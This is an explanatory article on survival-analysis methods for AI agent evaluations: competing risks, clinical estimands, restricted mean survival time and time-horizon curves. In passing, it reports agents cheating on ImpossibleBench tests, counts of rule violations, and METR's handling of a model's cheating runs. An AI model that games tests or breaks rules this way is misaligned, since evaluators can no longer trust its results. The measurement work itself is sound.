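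ImpossibleBench is a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke cites its finding that GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when the model could flag a task for a human. The model may have stopped before cheating, or the option may have made it less inclined to cheat while it was still working. The totals are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require a log of each attempt, with stopping and cheating recorded as different endings.

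### The Fine–Gray model

Evaluators often want to know how a feature such as the harness or the length of the prompt affects violations. They can model the cause-specific hazard, for example with the kind of regression that Bogdanov and colleagues used, which has one row of data for each step of each run:

log(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = αₜ + Xβ.

Here αₜ lets the hazard vary from step to step, X contains the run's features, and β contains their effects. When a run can end in several ways, the evaluator fits one such model for each type of ending. Once a run ends in any of these ways, it contributes no further steps to any of the models.

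Fine and Gray objected that a feature's effect on a cause-specific hazard doesn't directly show its effect on the probability of the event. In *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk* (1999), they proposed modelling the cumulative incidence, Fₖ(t), directly. Their model uses the subdistribution hazard, −d log(1 − Fₖ(t))/dt, and assumes that each feature multiplies it by a constant. To estimate it, the analyst keeps runs that ended in another way in the denominator, as if they could still have a violation.

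For the two agents above, this gives the following hazards:

| Block | First agent | Second agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/100 = 10.0% | 10/100 = 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10/90 = 11.1% | 4/90 = 4.4% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10/80 = 12.5% | 3/86 = 3.5% | 0.28 |

The Fine–Gray model, fitted to all 200 runs, summarizes the difference between the two agents as a ratio of about 0.55. The ratio correctly indicates that fewer of the second agent's runs end in a violation, but it does not explain why. It does not mean that the second agent breaks rules at about half the rate, because the rates among working agents are identical. The model's assumption of a constant ratio is also plainly wrong here.

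Documentation for the statistics package SAS makes the same criticism, that the coefficients do not link directly to an underlying real-world event rate. *for causal analysis of competing risks*, a post from the statistics training company Statistical Horizons, argues that the method is not valid for causal inference and can be completely misleading, and recommends cause-specific hazards instead. That is good advice for testing whether a change to the agent made it behave better. Fine–Gray is more useful for predicting how many runs in a known mix of tasks will end in a violation.

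### Five rules for interrupted runs

Drug regulators had a related problem with patients who stop taking a trial's drug or switch to another. ICH, the international council that harmonizes technical requirements for medicines, addressed it in a 2019 guideline, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (E9(R1)). ICH asks researchers to define an estimand, an exact statement of the quantity to be estimated, before they design the trial. The estimand has to cover intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. ICH classes the end of the study as administrative censoring, to be dealt with in the analysis, and not as an intercurrent event.

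ICH describes five strategies, and a trial can use different strategies for different events. To apply them to agents, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks under a human supervisor. The supervisor leaves 80 runs alone, and 48 of those succeed. In the other 20, the supervisor corrects the agent, which then continues, and 10 of those succeed.

| Strategy | Rule for the 20 runs | Question it answers | Success rate |
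|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final result, including the help | How often do the agent and supervisor succeed together? | 58% |
| Composite | Count the help as a failure | How often does the agent succeed without needing help? | 48% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result without the help | How often would the agent succeed if nobody stepped in? | 48% to 68% |
| While on treatment | Use only what happened before the help | How does the agent behave while it works alone? | Better suited to violations |
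| Principal stratum | Keep only tasks where neither of two agents would need help | Which agent is better on tasks that both can do alone? | Needs a second agent |

The treatment policy figure is the right one for a company that will employ a supervisor anyway, provided the company also knows that 20% of runs needed help. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a set of queries about the guideline, reports a view that this strategy can cover intercurrent events nobody has named, whereas the others require a list. This helps with agents, which often stop in ways the evaluator did not expect. ICH warns that the strategy generally can't handle terminal events such as death, because no later measurement exists. The same problem can arise when an agent's machine has been wiped, because there may be nothing left to grade.

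METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a similar choice about how to handle its cheating runs. Counting them as failures is a composite strategy, counting them as successes is a treatment policy strategy, and discarding them comes closest to a hypothetical strategy.

Hypothetical strategies usually need strong assumptions. Without any, the evaluator knows only that between none and all of the 20 runs would have succeeded. Unlike a doctor, though, an evaluator can often run the hypothetical case. If the harness saves the state just before each correction and lets the agent continue alone, and 3 of the 20 runs succeed, the estimate is 51%. ICH also insists on a precise scenario. "If no supervisor had been available" is clear enough, but "if the agent had not run out of context" could mean a larger context window, a better summary or a less wasteful agent, and each could give a different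 result.

The while-on-treatment strategy adds little for success here, because none of the 20 runs had succeeded before the supervisor stepped in. It makes more sense for violations, which the evaluator could count per thousand steps of unsupervised work. ICH urges particular care if interruptions differ between treatments, and asks for their timing to be reported with the result. A supervisor who steps in at the first sign of trouble will make an agent's unaided work look very safe, much as quitting made the second agent above look safe.

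The principal stratum strategy, the easiest to get wrong, compares agents on the tasks that neither would need help with. Dropping the runs in which the supervisor helped would give this agent 48 out of 80, or 60%, but that is not the same strategy. A weaker agent might need help on half its tasks and be scored only on the easier half, so the two agents would be compared on different sets of tasks. ICH distinguishes people who would have the event under a given treatment from people who happened to have it. In a trial, nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments, but an evaluator can run both agents on every task several times, choose the tasks that neither needs help with, and compare the agents on fresh runs of those tasks.

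### K-Bench: what happens if cut-off runs disappear

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded how 1,602 runs ended in August 2026. They took 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research agent and ran each one once on each of nine models in the same harness. A run succeeded if at least two of three language models judged that the scientist would be satisfied with no follow-up.

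| Ending | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped by itself | 1,354 | 47.4% |
| Full context window | 224 | 0% |
| Error | 14 | 0% |
| Stopped in the middle of a tool call | 10 | 0% |

The first row combines runs in which the agent answered correctly, answered incorrectly or gave up. The judges often noted that an agent had declared itself done when major work remained, and 767 of the 1,602 runs left no output file. A harness's record of why a run stopped is therefore only a starting point for classifying how the run ended.

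K-Bench labels 258 runs as truncated, ten more than the last three rows combined. They were concentrated in two models. The final column below shows what would happen if an evaluator dropped them:

| Model | Runs cut off | Success, all runs | Success, cut-off runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.9% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| Grok 4.5 | 11.2% | 46% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 25% | 25% |
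| Muse Spark 1.2 | 52.8% | 17% | 36% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 64.6% | 9% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.9% | 6% | 7% |

Muse Spark would more than double its score and overtake Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Nemotron would match Gemini, although neither Muse Spark nor Nemotron would have completed any more tasks. Treating the runs as censored would have a similar effect, because it assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others if they had continued.

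Runs that end because the context window is full should be counted as a competing event, not dropped, because the agent's own behaviour was mostly what filled the window. Brueckner and colleagues attribute the difference in how often models were cut off to how fast each one used up its window. Window size doesn't explain it, since Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark had identical windows of about a million tokens, and Gemma, with the smallest window, was cut off in only 7.9% of its runs. The judges tagged 30.5% of Muse Spark's assessments for long loops of nearly identical failing commands, compared with 5.1% across all models.

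There is reason for some caution about the success rate of exactly zero. The judges' instructions refer to a banner that marks cut-off runs, which may have made the judges stricter. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses automatic tests instead of judges, some timed-out runs do pass. The result is also specific to K-Bench's harness, and a harness that summarized the conversation more aggressively might have allowed some runs to succeed.

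Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 requests for K-Bench and, because some models decline certain requests as unsafe, instead removed the 22 that at least one of the nine models did not complete. The remaining requests are close to a principal stratum, since every model keeps the same tasks. But K-Bench therefore provides no information about requests near a safety boundary. An evaluator who wants to compare refusals has to keep them as a separate ending.

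### When excluding a run is legitimate

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the agent is a much better reason to exclude a run. Buchanan and colleagues excluded such faults from their Terminal-Bench analysis but kept the agents' timeouts. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests the analysis of brain recordings, and *TerminalWorld* (2026), which tests command-line work, rerun set-up failures and keep failures caused by the agent.

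Faults are hard to classify when the agent might have caused them. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair broken servers, classifies them by when they occur. If something fails before the agent starts work, the evaluators try again without recording a score. Any later failure counts, including when the agent has disabled its own network connection. If the damage stops the grader from running, the agent gets zero. An agent therefore can't get another attempt by breaking its environment, but it may occasionally lose points for a server fault it didn't cause.

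*SkillsBench* (2026) scores every run without a result as zero, whatever the cause. Only 78 of its 9,396 runs had no result, so the rule changes the overall score by less than one percentage point. In 72 of those runs, a shell command had exceeded its time limit, which may well be the agent's fault.

Such a rule would be much harsher on *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster. Its main comparison has 768 scored runs, but another 349 went unscored, mostly because the model's provider failed or the infrastructure cancelled them. The evaluators replaced these runs and chose which runs to score by completion time and status, never by result. They still scored timeouts and memory failures that the agent had caused.

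Replacing interrupted runs can introduce a bias even if faults occur at random, because long runs are more exposed to them. Suppose half the runs on a task succeed after one hour, the other half fail after eight, and each hour carries a 10% chance of a server fault. About 90% of the short runs avoid a fault, but only 43% of the long ones do. If the evaluator replaces each interrupted run with a new one until a run finishes, 68% of the completed runs will be successes instead of 50%. Treating the interrupted runs as censored and using the Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the correct 50%. Resuming the interrupted run from a saved state also works, if the state is complete.

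Sometimes whole tasks are missing from the results. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure issues. The missing problems are 4.6% of the benchmark, so without further assumptions the full score could fall anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide. That range may be acceptable for tracking broad progress, but it is too wide to separate two models three points apart.

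Readers can calculate such a range only if the evaluator reports what is missing. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reruns a task when the test set-up decided the outcome, and records each new run beside the one it replaces. Others can then check whether the replacements were systematically shorter or more successful than the originals were on track to be.

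## Restricted mean survival time and curves that cross

Even when an evaluator has classified every ending correctly, which of two agents scores higher can depend on the length of the window. Suppose that with unlimited time, agent A solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks, each in one hour, and agent B solves 80%, each in two hours. A leads 50% to 0% with a 90-minute window, but B leads 80% to 50% with a window of two hours or more.

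A success rate at one moment leaves out everything before and after it. The systematic review *Methods for non-proportional hazards in clinical trials* (2024) warns that a difference measured at one time may be much larger or smaller at other times, or even reversed.

Clinical trials more often report a hazard ratio, which is one group's hazard divided by the other's. It is usually estimated with the Cox model, which assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio stays the same throughout. For B relative to A, the ratio is zero at one hour, when only A solves anything, and infinite at two hours, when only B does. Statistical software will still return a single number, but that number depends on the observation window. An evaluator who stops at 90 minutes gets zero, and one who stops later gets an average of the two extremes, which is not the ratio at either time. More generally, when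 hazards are not proportional, the estimated ratio depends on the study's censoring pattern, according to *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* (2025).

### Hazards can cross when success rates don't

The fast and slow harnesses from the example about short windows can each solve 80% of tasks, with mean solving times of 20 and 40 minutes. The fast one always has the higher success rate until both level off. Its hazard, however, soon falls below the slow one's:

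| Time | Fast harness, hazard per minute | Slow harness, hazard per minute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| 2 hours | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The fast harness looks worse after an hour because it has already solved nearly everything it can. Most of its remaining runs are on impossible tasks, while the slow harness still has plenty of solvable ones left. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (2025) calls this problem the hazard ratio's built-in selection bias. Survival curves avoid it because they include every run from the start, not only those still going at a given time.

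### The area under the curve

Restricted mean survival time (RMST) is the average event-free time up to a chosen limit τ. If T is the time of the event,

RMST(τ) = E[min(T, τ)] = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt.

We can see why the average equals an area by drawing each of n runs as a horizontal bar with height 1/n and length min(T, τ), then stacking the bars with the longest at the bottom. The outline of the stack is S(t), and its area is the average length. If the evaluator watches every run until the event or τ, RMST is the average of the recorded times, with τ entered for each run that had no event by then.

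If some runs are censored earlier, the evaluator adds up the rectangles under the Kaplan–Meier curve. For the ten runs in the first worked example, with τ = 100 steps, this gives

20 × 1 + 20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.675 + 30 × 0.54 = 74.5 steps.

On average, the task stays unsolved for about 74 of the first 100 steps. A low RMST is good when the event is success and bad when it is a failure.

To calculate the uncertainty, let Aⱼ be the area under the curve from event time tⱼ to τ. With dⱼ events among nⱼ runs at that time, the estimated variance is

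Σⱼ Aⱼ² × dⱼ / (nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)).

An early event has a large Aⱼ because it lowers the whole curve after it. For the ten runs, the standard error is about 10 steps, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 55 to 94 steps.

To compare two agents, the evaluator subtracts one RMST from the other. If their runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two variances. If both agents attempted the same tasks, it is safer to resample whole tasks many times and recalculate the difference each time.

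The difference between two RMSTs is in ordinary units such as minutes. The two harnesses have equal success rates at four hours, but their RMSTs are 64 and 80 minutes, so the faster one saves an average of 16 minutes per task. If we measure money spent instead of time, and unsolved runs continue to the limit, RMST is the average cost of a run.

### From tarred mice to cancer trials

The measure goes back at least to 1949, when Irwin's *The Standard Error of an Estimate of Expectation of Life* derived the uncertainty of an expectation of life "limited to n years". Irwin's example used an experiment in which researchers painted mice with tar and recorded when tumours appeared. Irwin estimated that the mice would have stayed free of tumours for 15.4 weeks on average if none had died, with a standard error of 0.6 weeks. This estimate answers a hypothetical question of the kind that ICH now asks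 researchers to state explicitly.

The measure became a serious alternative to the hazard ratio much later. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, showed how to design a trial around it and argued that the hazard ratio should not be the general measure of a treatment's effect. They compared two cancer trials with hazard ratios of similar strength, 1.16 in ASTEC and 0.85 in OE02. Over five years, the groups' mean survival differed by about one month in ASTEC and 3.5 months in OE02, because far fewer patients died in ASTEC. Uno, Claggett, Tian and colleagues (2014), in *Moving beyond the hazard ratio*, made a similar case to cancer doctors and advised researchers who don't know how a treatment's effect will change over time to choose in advance a clinically meaningful measure that doesn't depend on a model.

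### The two agents again

For agents A and B, RMST is the average time a task stays unsolved:

| τ | Solved by A | Solved by B | Mean unsolved time, A | Mean unsolved time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 30 min | 50% | 0% | 1.25 h | 1.5 h |
| 2 h | 50% | 80% | 1.5 h | 2.0 h |
| 3 h 40 min | 50% | 80% | 2.3 h | 2.3 h |
| 8 h | 50% | 80% | 4.5 h | 3.2 h |

B overtakes A on success rate at two hours but on RMST only at about 3 hours 40 minutes. Between one and two hours, A has solved half the tasks and B none, which gives A an average lead of 30 minutes per task. After that, B's success rate is 30 percentage points higher, so A's lead shrinks by 18 minutes each hour and disappears after 1 hour 40 minutes.

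The right measure depends on the consequences of a delay. If a report is due in two hours, only the success rate at two hours matters, and B is better. If a broken website loses money every minute until somebody fixes it, RMST is the better measure, with τ set to the time when a human engineer would take over.

Crossing curves can also suggest using both agents. If B can solve everything that A can, the user could run A for an hour and then start B on the unsolved tasks. Half the tasks would be solved after one hour and another 30% after three, so the mean unsolved time at τ = 8 would be 3.0 hours, slightly shorter than with B alone.

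### Crossing curves in two cancer trials

The curves crossed in IPASS, a well-known lung cancer trial published in 2009. It compared gefitinib, a drug that targets the protein EGFR, with chemotherapy in 1,217 patients in East Asia who smoked little or not at all. The endpoint was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. According to *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy*, gefitinib was worse than chemotherapy at three months, equal at six and better at twelve. The hazard ratio alone, 0.74 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.85, looks like a steady advantage for gefitinib.

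The median would not have summarized the results any better. *Advances in molecular-based personalized non-small-cell lung cancer therapy* reports median progression-free survival of 5.7 months with gefitinib and 5.8 months with chemotherapy, but at twelve months 24.9% of the gefitinib group were free of progression, compared with 6.7% of the chemotherapy group.

The curves crossed because the trial combined patients whose tumours had an EGFR mutation, who did better on gefitinib than on chemotherapy, with patients whose tumours didn't, who did worse. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* reports that median progression-free survival among patients with the mutation was 9.5 months on gefitinib and 6.3 months on chemotherapy. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* reports that tumours without the mutation responded in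 1.1% of cases on gefitinib, compared with 23.5% on chemotherapy. Only 437 patients had a testable tumour sample, but both effects were large.

When the curves cross, the evaluator should also check whether the benchmark mixes different kinds of tasks. One agent may fix small bugs quickly but almost always fail at large redesigns. Separate results for each kind of task would then be more useful than an average. It is best to choose the categories before the runs, because an evaluator who tries enough ways of dividing the results will find a contrast in almost any set.

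A trial of nivolumab for oesophageal cancer shows the same delay between the two measures as agents A and B. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the data on the trial's 419 patients from the published curves, which crossed at about five months.

| | At 6 months | At 12 months |
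|---|---|---|
| Difference in survival, nivolumab minus chemotherapy | +6 points | +12 points |
| Difference in RMST | −0.18 months | +0.41 months |

At six months more patients were alive in the nivolumab group, but the group's average survival time up to then was still shorter because of its early deaths. Both RMST differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the 12-point difference in survival was not (95% confidence interval 2 to 22 points).

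### Agents against people

Performance curves for agents and people can also cross. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave both the same machine learning research problems. Agents scored higher with two hours, but human experts scored higher with more time. An evaluator who used a two-hour window would have concluded that agents were the better researchers.

The crossing has since moved from hours to days. *When Agents Slow Down* compares agents with past contestants in programming contests that reward better solutions to a problem with no known optimum. In one contest, two agent systems levelled off during runs of up to 72 hours, while the human contestants kept improving for days and the top ten overtook both agents. One of those systems used GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models may have moved the crossing again. The top ten are also a very strong comparison group, since few programmers could place that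 high.

Both comparisons use scores that can keep rising, so no single moment counts as success. To apply RMST, an evaluator would have to choose a threshold score and measure how long each agent or person takes to reach it. A low threshold would favour the agents, because they improve quickly at first, while a high one would favour the people.

### What 20 steps can show

In their marshmallow test, Bogdanov and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier curves, a hazard model and RMST together, which is rare in agent studies. They tested eight models, all now old, under 64 combinations of conditions. They varied the agent's persona (such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows), whether it could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting. They treated agents that waited through all 20 steps as censored.

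The agent claimed the small reward at the first opportunity in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%. The RMST was 16.47 steps. In the hazard model, a child persona multiplied the odds of claiming at any given step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona, and an elderly persona multiplied them by 5.60. Requiring the agent to question itself raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference. The 17.6% is therefore an average over deliberately provocative conditions, and removing the personas brought the rate close to zero.

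Some of the summary figures are inconsistent. If a full wait counted as 20 steps, the 82.45% of runs that waited would alone contribute 16.49 to the RMST, which is more than the reported total. A full wait seems to count as 19 steps, probably because the step numbers start at 0. The agents that claimed would then have done so after about 4.6 steps on average. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of about 17 steps for these agents, which is impossible if the mean is 4.6.

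A weakness of RMST for unwanted events is that it changes little when they happen late. In the study, the chance of claiming rose again between steps 14 and 19 for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. If 10% of agents claim at step 0, the RMST falls by 1.9 steps, but if the same share claims at step 17, it falls by only 0.2. An evaluator who is worried about late failures also needs to look at the hazard at each step.

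The study can't show whether the hazard of those two models would have kept rising, because every run stopped at step 20. A longer test wouldn't simply continue the same curve, because the prompts told agents how many of the 20 minutes had passed. An agent at step 18 knew that the larger reward was close, but in a 200-step test it would know that it had barely started.

### Choosing τ

RMST depends on τ, and Royston and Parmar acknowledge that researchers might be tempted to pick the value that gives the most significant result. Fixing τ before seeing the data protects against this, but if patients join late or drop out, there may be too little follow-up at the chosen time.

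The survival curve must be known up to τ in both groups. *Causal Effect Estimation on Restricted Mean Survival Time in Case-Cohort Studies* (2026) requires τ to be below the longest follow-up time in each group, because extending a curve beyond its data biases the estimate. Small subgroups run out of data sooner. In simulated trials in *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials* (2026), at least one subgroup's curve was undefined before τ in 12% of trials with τ at 15 months, 34% at 18 months and 75% at 24 months.

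Some statisticians let the observed follow-up determine τ. Tian and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under mild conditions, the usual confidence intervals remain valid even if τ is the longest follow-up time observed. Klinglmüller and colleagues object that the quantity being estimated then varies with the data, which makes it harder to interpret. They prefer a fixed τ for trials meant to confirm an effect. As a compromise, Royston and Parmar suggest choosing τ using the precision of the estimated difference but not the difference itself.

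The choice of τ doesn't always change the result much. *Bayesian analysis of restricted mean survival time adjusted for covariates using pseudo-observations* (2025) applied five rules for choosing τ to one dataset and got values from 4.6 to 6.7 years. The Kaplan–Meier estimates stayed between 0.56 and 0.62, but the confidence interval widened from 0.25–0.92 at the shortest τ to 0.10–1.08 at the longest. When curves cross, the choice can reverse the ranking, as it does for agents A and B.

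The case for fixing τ is stronger for agents than for patients, because the evaluator controls how long each run lasts and seldom gets less follow-up than planned. If every run has the same window, the evaluator can plot the difference in RMST for every τ up to that limit, which shows readers whether the ranking depends on τ. Anyone who then claims a significant difference at the most favourable τ has to correct for having looked at all the others.

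RMST is harder to use when tasks have different time limits. Suppose half the tasks have a limit of one hour and the other half have a limit of eight hours. After the first hour, the curve is estimated only from the tasks with the longer limit, which the evaluator probably gave more time because they are harder. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the other tasks would have behaved the same way, so RMST beyond one hour is not reliable for the whole benchmark.

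### Objections to RMST

One objection is that RMST is less likely to detect a real difference. In Klinglmüller and colleagues' simulations, it usually had less statistical power than tests based on the log-rank test, the standard way to check whether two survival curves differ. Most of their scenarios involved treatments whose effect grew over time. Royston and Parmar found the opposite when they used a kidney cancer trial to explore an effect that fades:

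| Treatment effect | Patients needed, RMST | Patients needed, log-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ratio | 1,790 | 1,656 |
| Fades over time | 1,280 | 1,621 |

Both results follow because RMST is the area under a curve. An early difference between the curves keeps adding to the area until τ, while a late one has little time to do so. RMST is therefore sensitive when one agent is faster, but weak at detecting that another eventually solves a few more tasks. The success rate at the end of a long window is better for detecting that.

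A more basic objection is that RMST is still an average. Dehbi, Royston and Hackshaw (2017), in *Life expectancy difference and life expectancy ratio*, simulated a trial in which the treatment reduced mean survival time by 15% in the first seven months and tripled it afterwards. Over the whole trial the gain was 0.4 months, or 6%, which would suggest that the treatment has little effect. They conclude that no single average can describe such a case and recommend separate figures for the early and late periods.

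That is sensible advice, but they split the simulated trial where its curves crossed, which researchers know only after seeing the data. Splitting there maximizes both the early loss and the late gain. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the periods in advance, such as the first hour and the rest of the working day.

RMST also can't correct for infrequent checks. Dehbi and colleagues describe immunotherapy trials in which the median time to progression coincided with the first scan, which means that many patients' cancers had progressed earlier. If an evaluator runs the tests only every 100 steps, an agent that succeeds at step 110 has the same recorded time as one that succeeds at step 190.

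### Time lost to each kind of ending

When a run can end in several ways, RMST gives the average time before any of them. The remaining time, τ − RMST(τ), is the restricted mean time lost. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* attributes this measure to Andersen and expresses it in years of life lost before τ. Since 1 − S(t) is the sum of the cumulative incidences Fₖ(t), the time lost can be divided between the endings:

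τ − RMST(τ) = Σₖ ∫₀^τ Fₖ(t) dt.

The two agents from the competing-risks example have the same hazard of a violation in every block of 100 steps, but one of them sometimes gives up. Suppose that violations happen at the start of a block and all other endings at its end. The 300 steps of an average run then divide as follows:

| | Agent that never gives up | Agent that sometimes gives up |
|---|---|---|
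| Still working | 140 | 109 |
| Lost to violations | 60 | 41 |
| After a normal finish | 100 | 88 |
| After giving up | 0 | 62 |

These figures depend on when each ending happens, unlike the final cumulative incidence. A violation at step 0 counts as 300 lost steps, while one at step 200 counts as 100. This weighting makes sense if a violation stops useful work, but not if the harm is the same whenever it occurs, as with a leaked password.

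The term "time lost" doesn't fit a run that finishes normally, because the user has the result for the rest of the window. For a success endpoint, the area under the cumulative incidence curve up to τ, the end of the window, is the average time the user has a correct answer. Subtracting this area from τ gives the mean unsolved time. A run that submits a wrong answer after ten minutes therefore counts as unsolved until τ, not as censored.

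The second agent in the table loses 19 fewer steps to violations only because of the 62 steps after it gives up, so an evaluator should report the full breakdown of steps, not only the row for violations.

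## Task length as a time axis: what time-horizon curves show about failure rates

The curves in the earlier sections plot events against the time or steps an agent has used. METR's time-horizon curve also starts near 100% and falls, so it looks like a survival curve, but its horizontal axis shows how long each task takes a person. Several researchers have used it to ask whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. The answer affects how long an evaluator needs to observe a run. If the hazard fell during a run, an agent that got through the first hour would be fairly unlikely to fail later, and short windows would catch most failures.

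### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run the agent on all the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because p(h) = 1/(1 + 1). Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β, so a larger slope β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. Solving p(t) = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes.

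METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest measured 50% horizon in January 2026 at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and uses a new task suite, TH2, whose tasks should take people far longer than those in the previous suite, TH1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons grew a little less than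 fourfold per year.

These trends also depend on the token budget, as AISI's cyber tests showed.

### Half-lives and falling hazards

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed the simplest survival model, in which the hazard of failure is constant for each minute a human would need to do the task. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data well. It gives a success rate of 2^(−t/h) on a task of length t, where h is the 50% time horizon, so the horizon is a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

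Fergus Hamilton's blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents* (January 2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The scale s stretches the curve, while the shape κ determines whether the hazard falls over time (κ below 1), stays constant (κ equal to 1) or rises (κ above 1). Hamilton found a κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord revised the earlier hypothesis, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard systematically declines as the task goes on.

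The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the three curves predict:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.8 | 42 minutes | 46 seconds | 25% |

Compared with a constant hazard, the other two curves predict a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks.

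All three curves measure the hazard per hour of human time, but an agent's token use may not grow in proportion to that time. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard per token, and the tokens a task needs grow as t^0.8, where t is human time. This exponent is within the range AISI found. The agent's total hazard on a task then also grows as t^0.8, which gives a Weibull curve with shape 0.8. An analyst using human time would conclude that the hazard falls as tasks get longer, even though the hazard per token is constant.

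### Why a mixture of tasks looks like a falling hazard

A bigger problem is that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour.

| Task length | Success, easier half | Success, harder half | Success overall | Average hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
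| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.45 per hour |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.29 per hour |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.16 per hour |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.11 per hour |

The pooled hazard falls from 0.45 per hour in the first hour to 0.11 per hour between hours four and eight because the harder tasks drop out first. The hazard does not fall for any individual task as the agent works on it. Harder tasks supply 29% of the successes at one hour but under 3% at four hours, and from then on the overall curve falls at nearly the same rate as the curve for the easier tasks.

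Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data show that difficulty does vary. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed for 83% of the combinations of model and task. If task length were the only thing affecting a model's chances, the figure would be about 60%.

### What the curve leaves open

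Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out exactly how much the curve can tell us. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty Z, and the chance of completing it is

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k).

The shape parameter k describes the hazard within a single task. Averaging over task difficulties gives the horizon curve for all tasks together, which Hamilton's κ describes.

Zhao proves that a logistic horizon curve with slope β can come from tasks with any Weibull shape k of at least β. If β is 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could fall (k = 0.8), stay constant (k = 1) or rise (k = 2), and a suitable mix of difficulties would give the same curve. Similarly, a Weibull fit with shape κ can come from any k of at least κ. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the curves are identical at every point. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had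 a constant hazard, but the pooled data gave a Weibull shape of 0.53, lower than any Hamilton reported for leading models.

The bound is one-sided because mixing tasks can make a rising hazard look like a falling one, but not the reverse. A slope above 1 would therefore be evidence that the hazard rises within tasks. Readers can check for such a slope using METR's two published values, because it would put the 80% horizon above a quarter of the 50% horizon. Zhao's slope estimates exceeded 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's original data, including GPT-5, but for only one of 20 in TH1.1.

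Hamilton's fits and Ord's revision therefore don't contradict the recovery model from the section on late failures, in which the hazard rises as uncorrected errors accumulate. They also give an evaluator no grounds for stopping a run early because it has gone well so far.

### Running the same task twice

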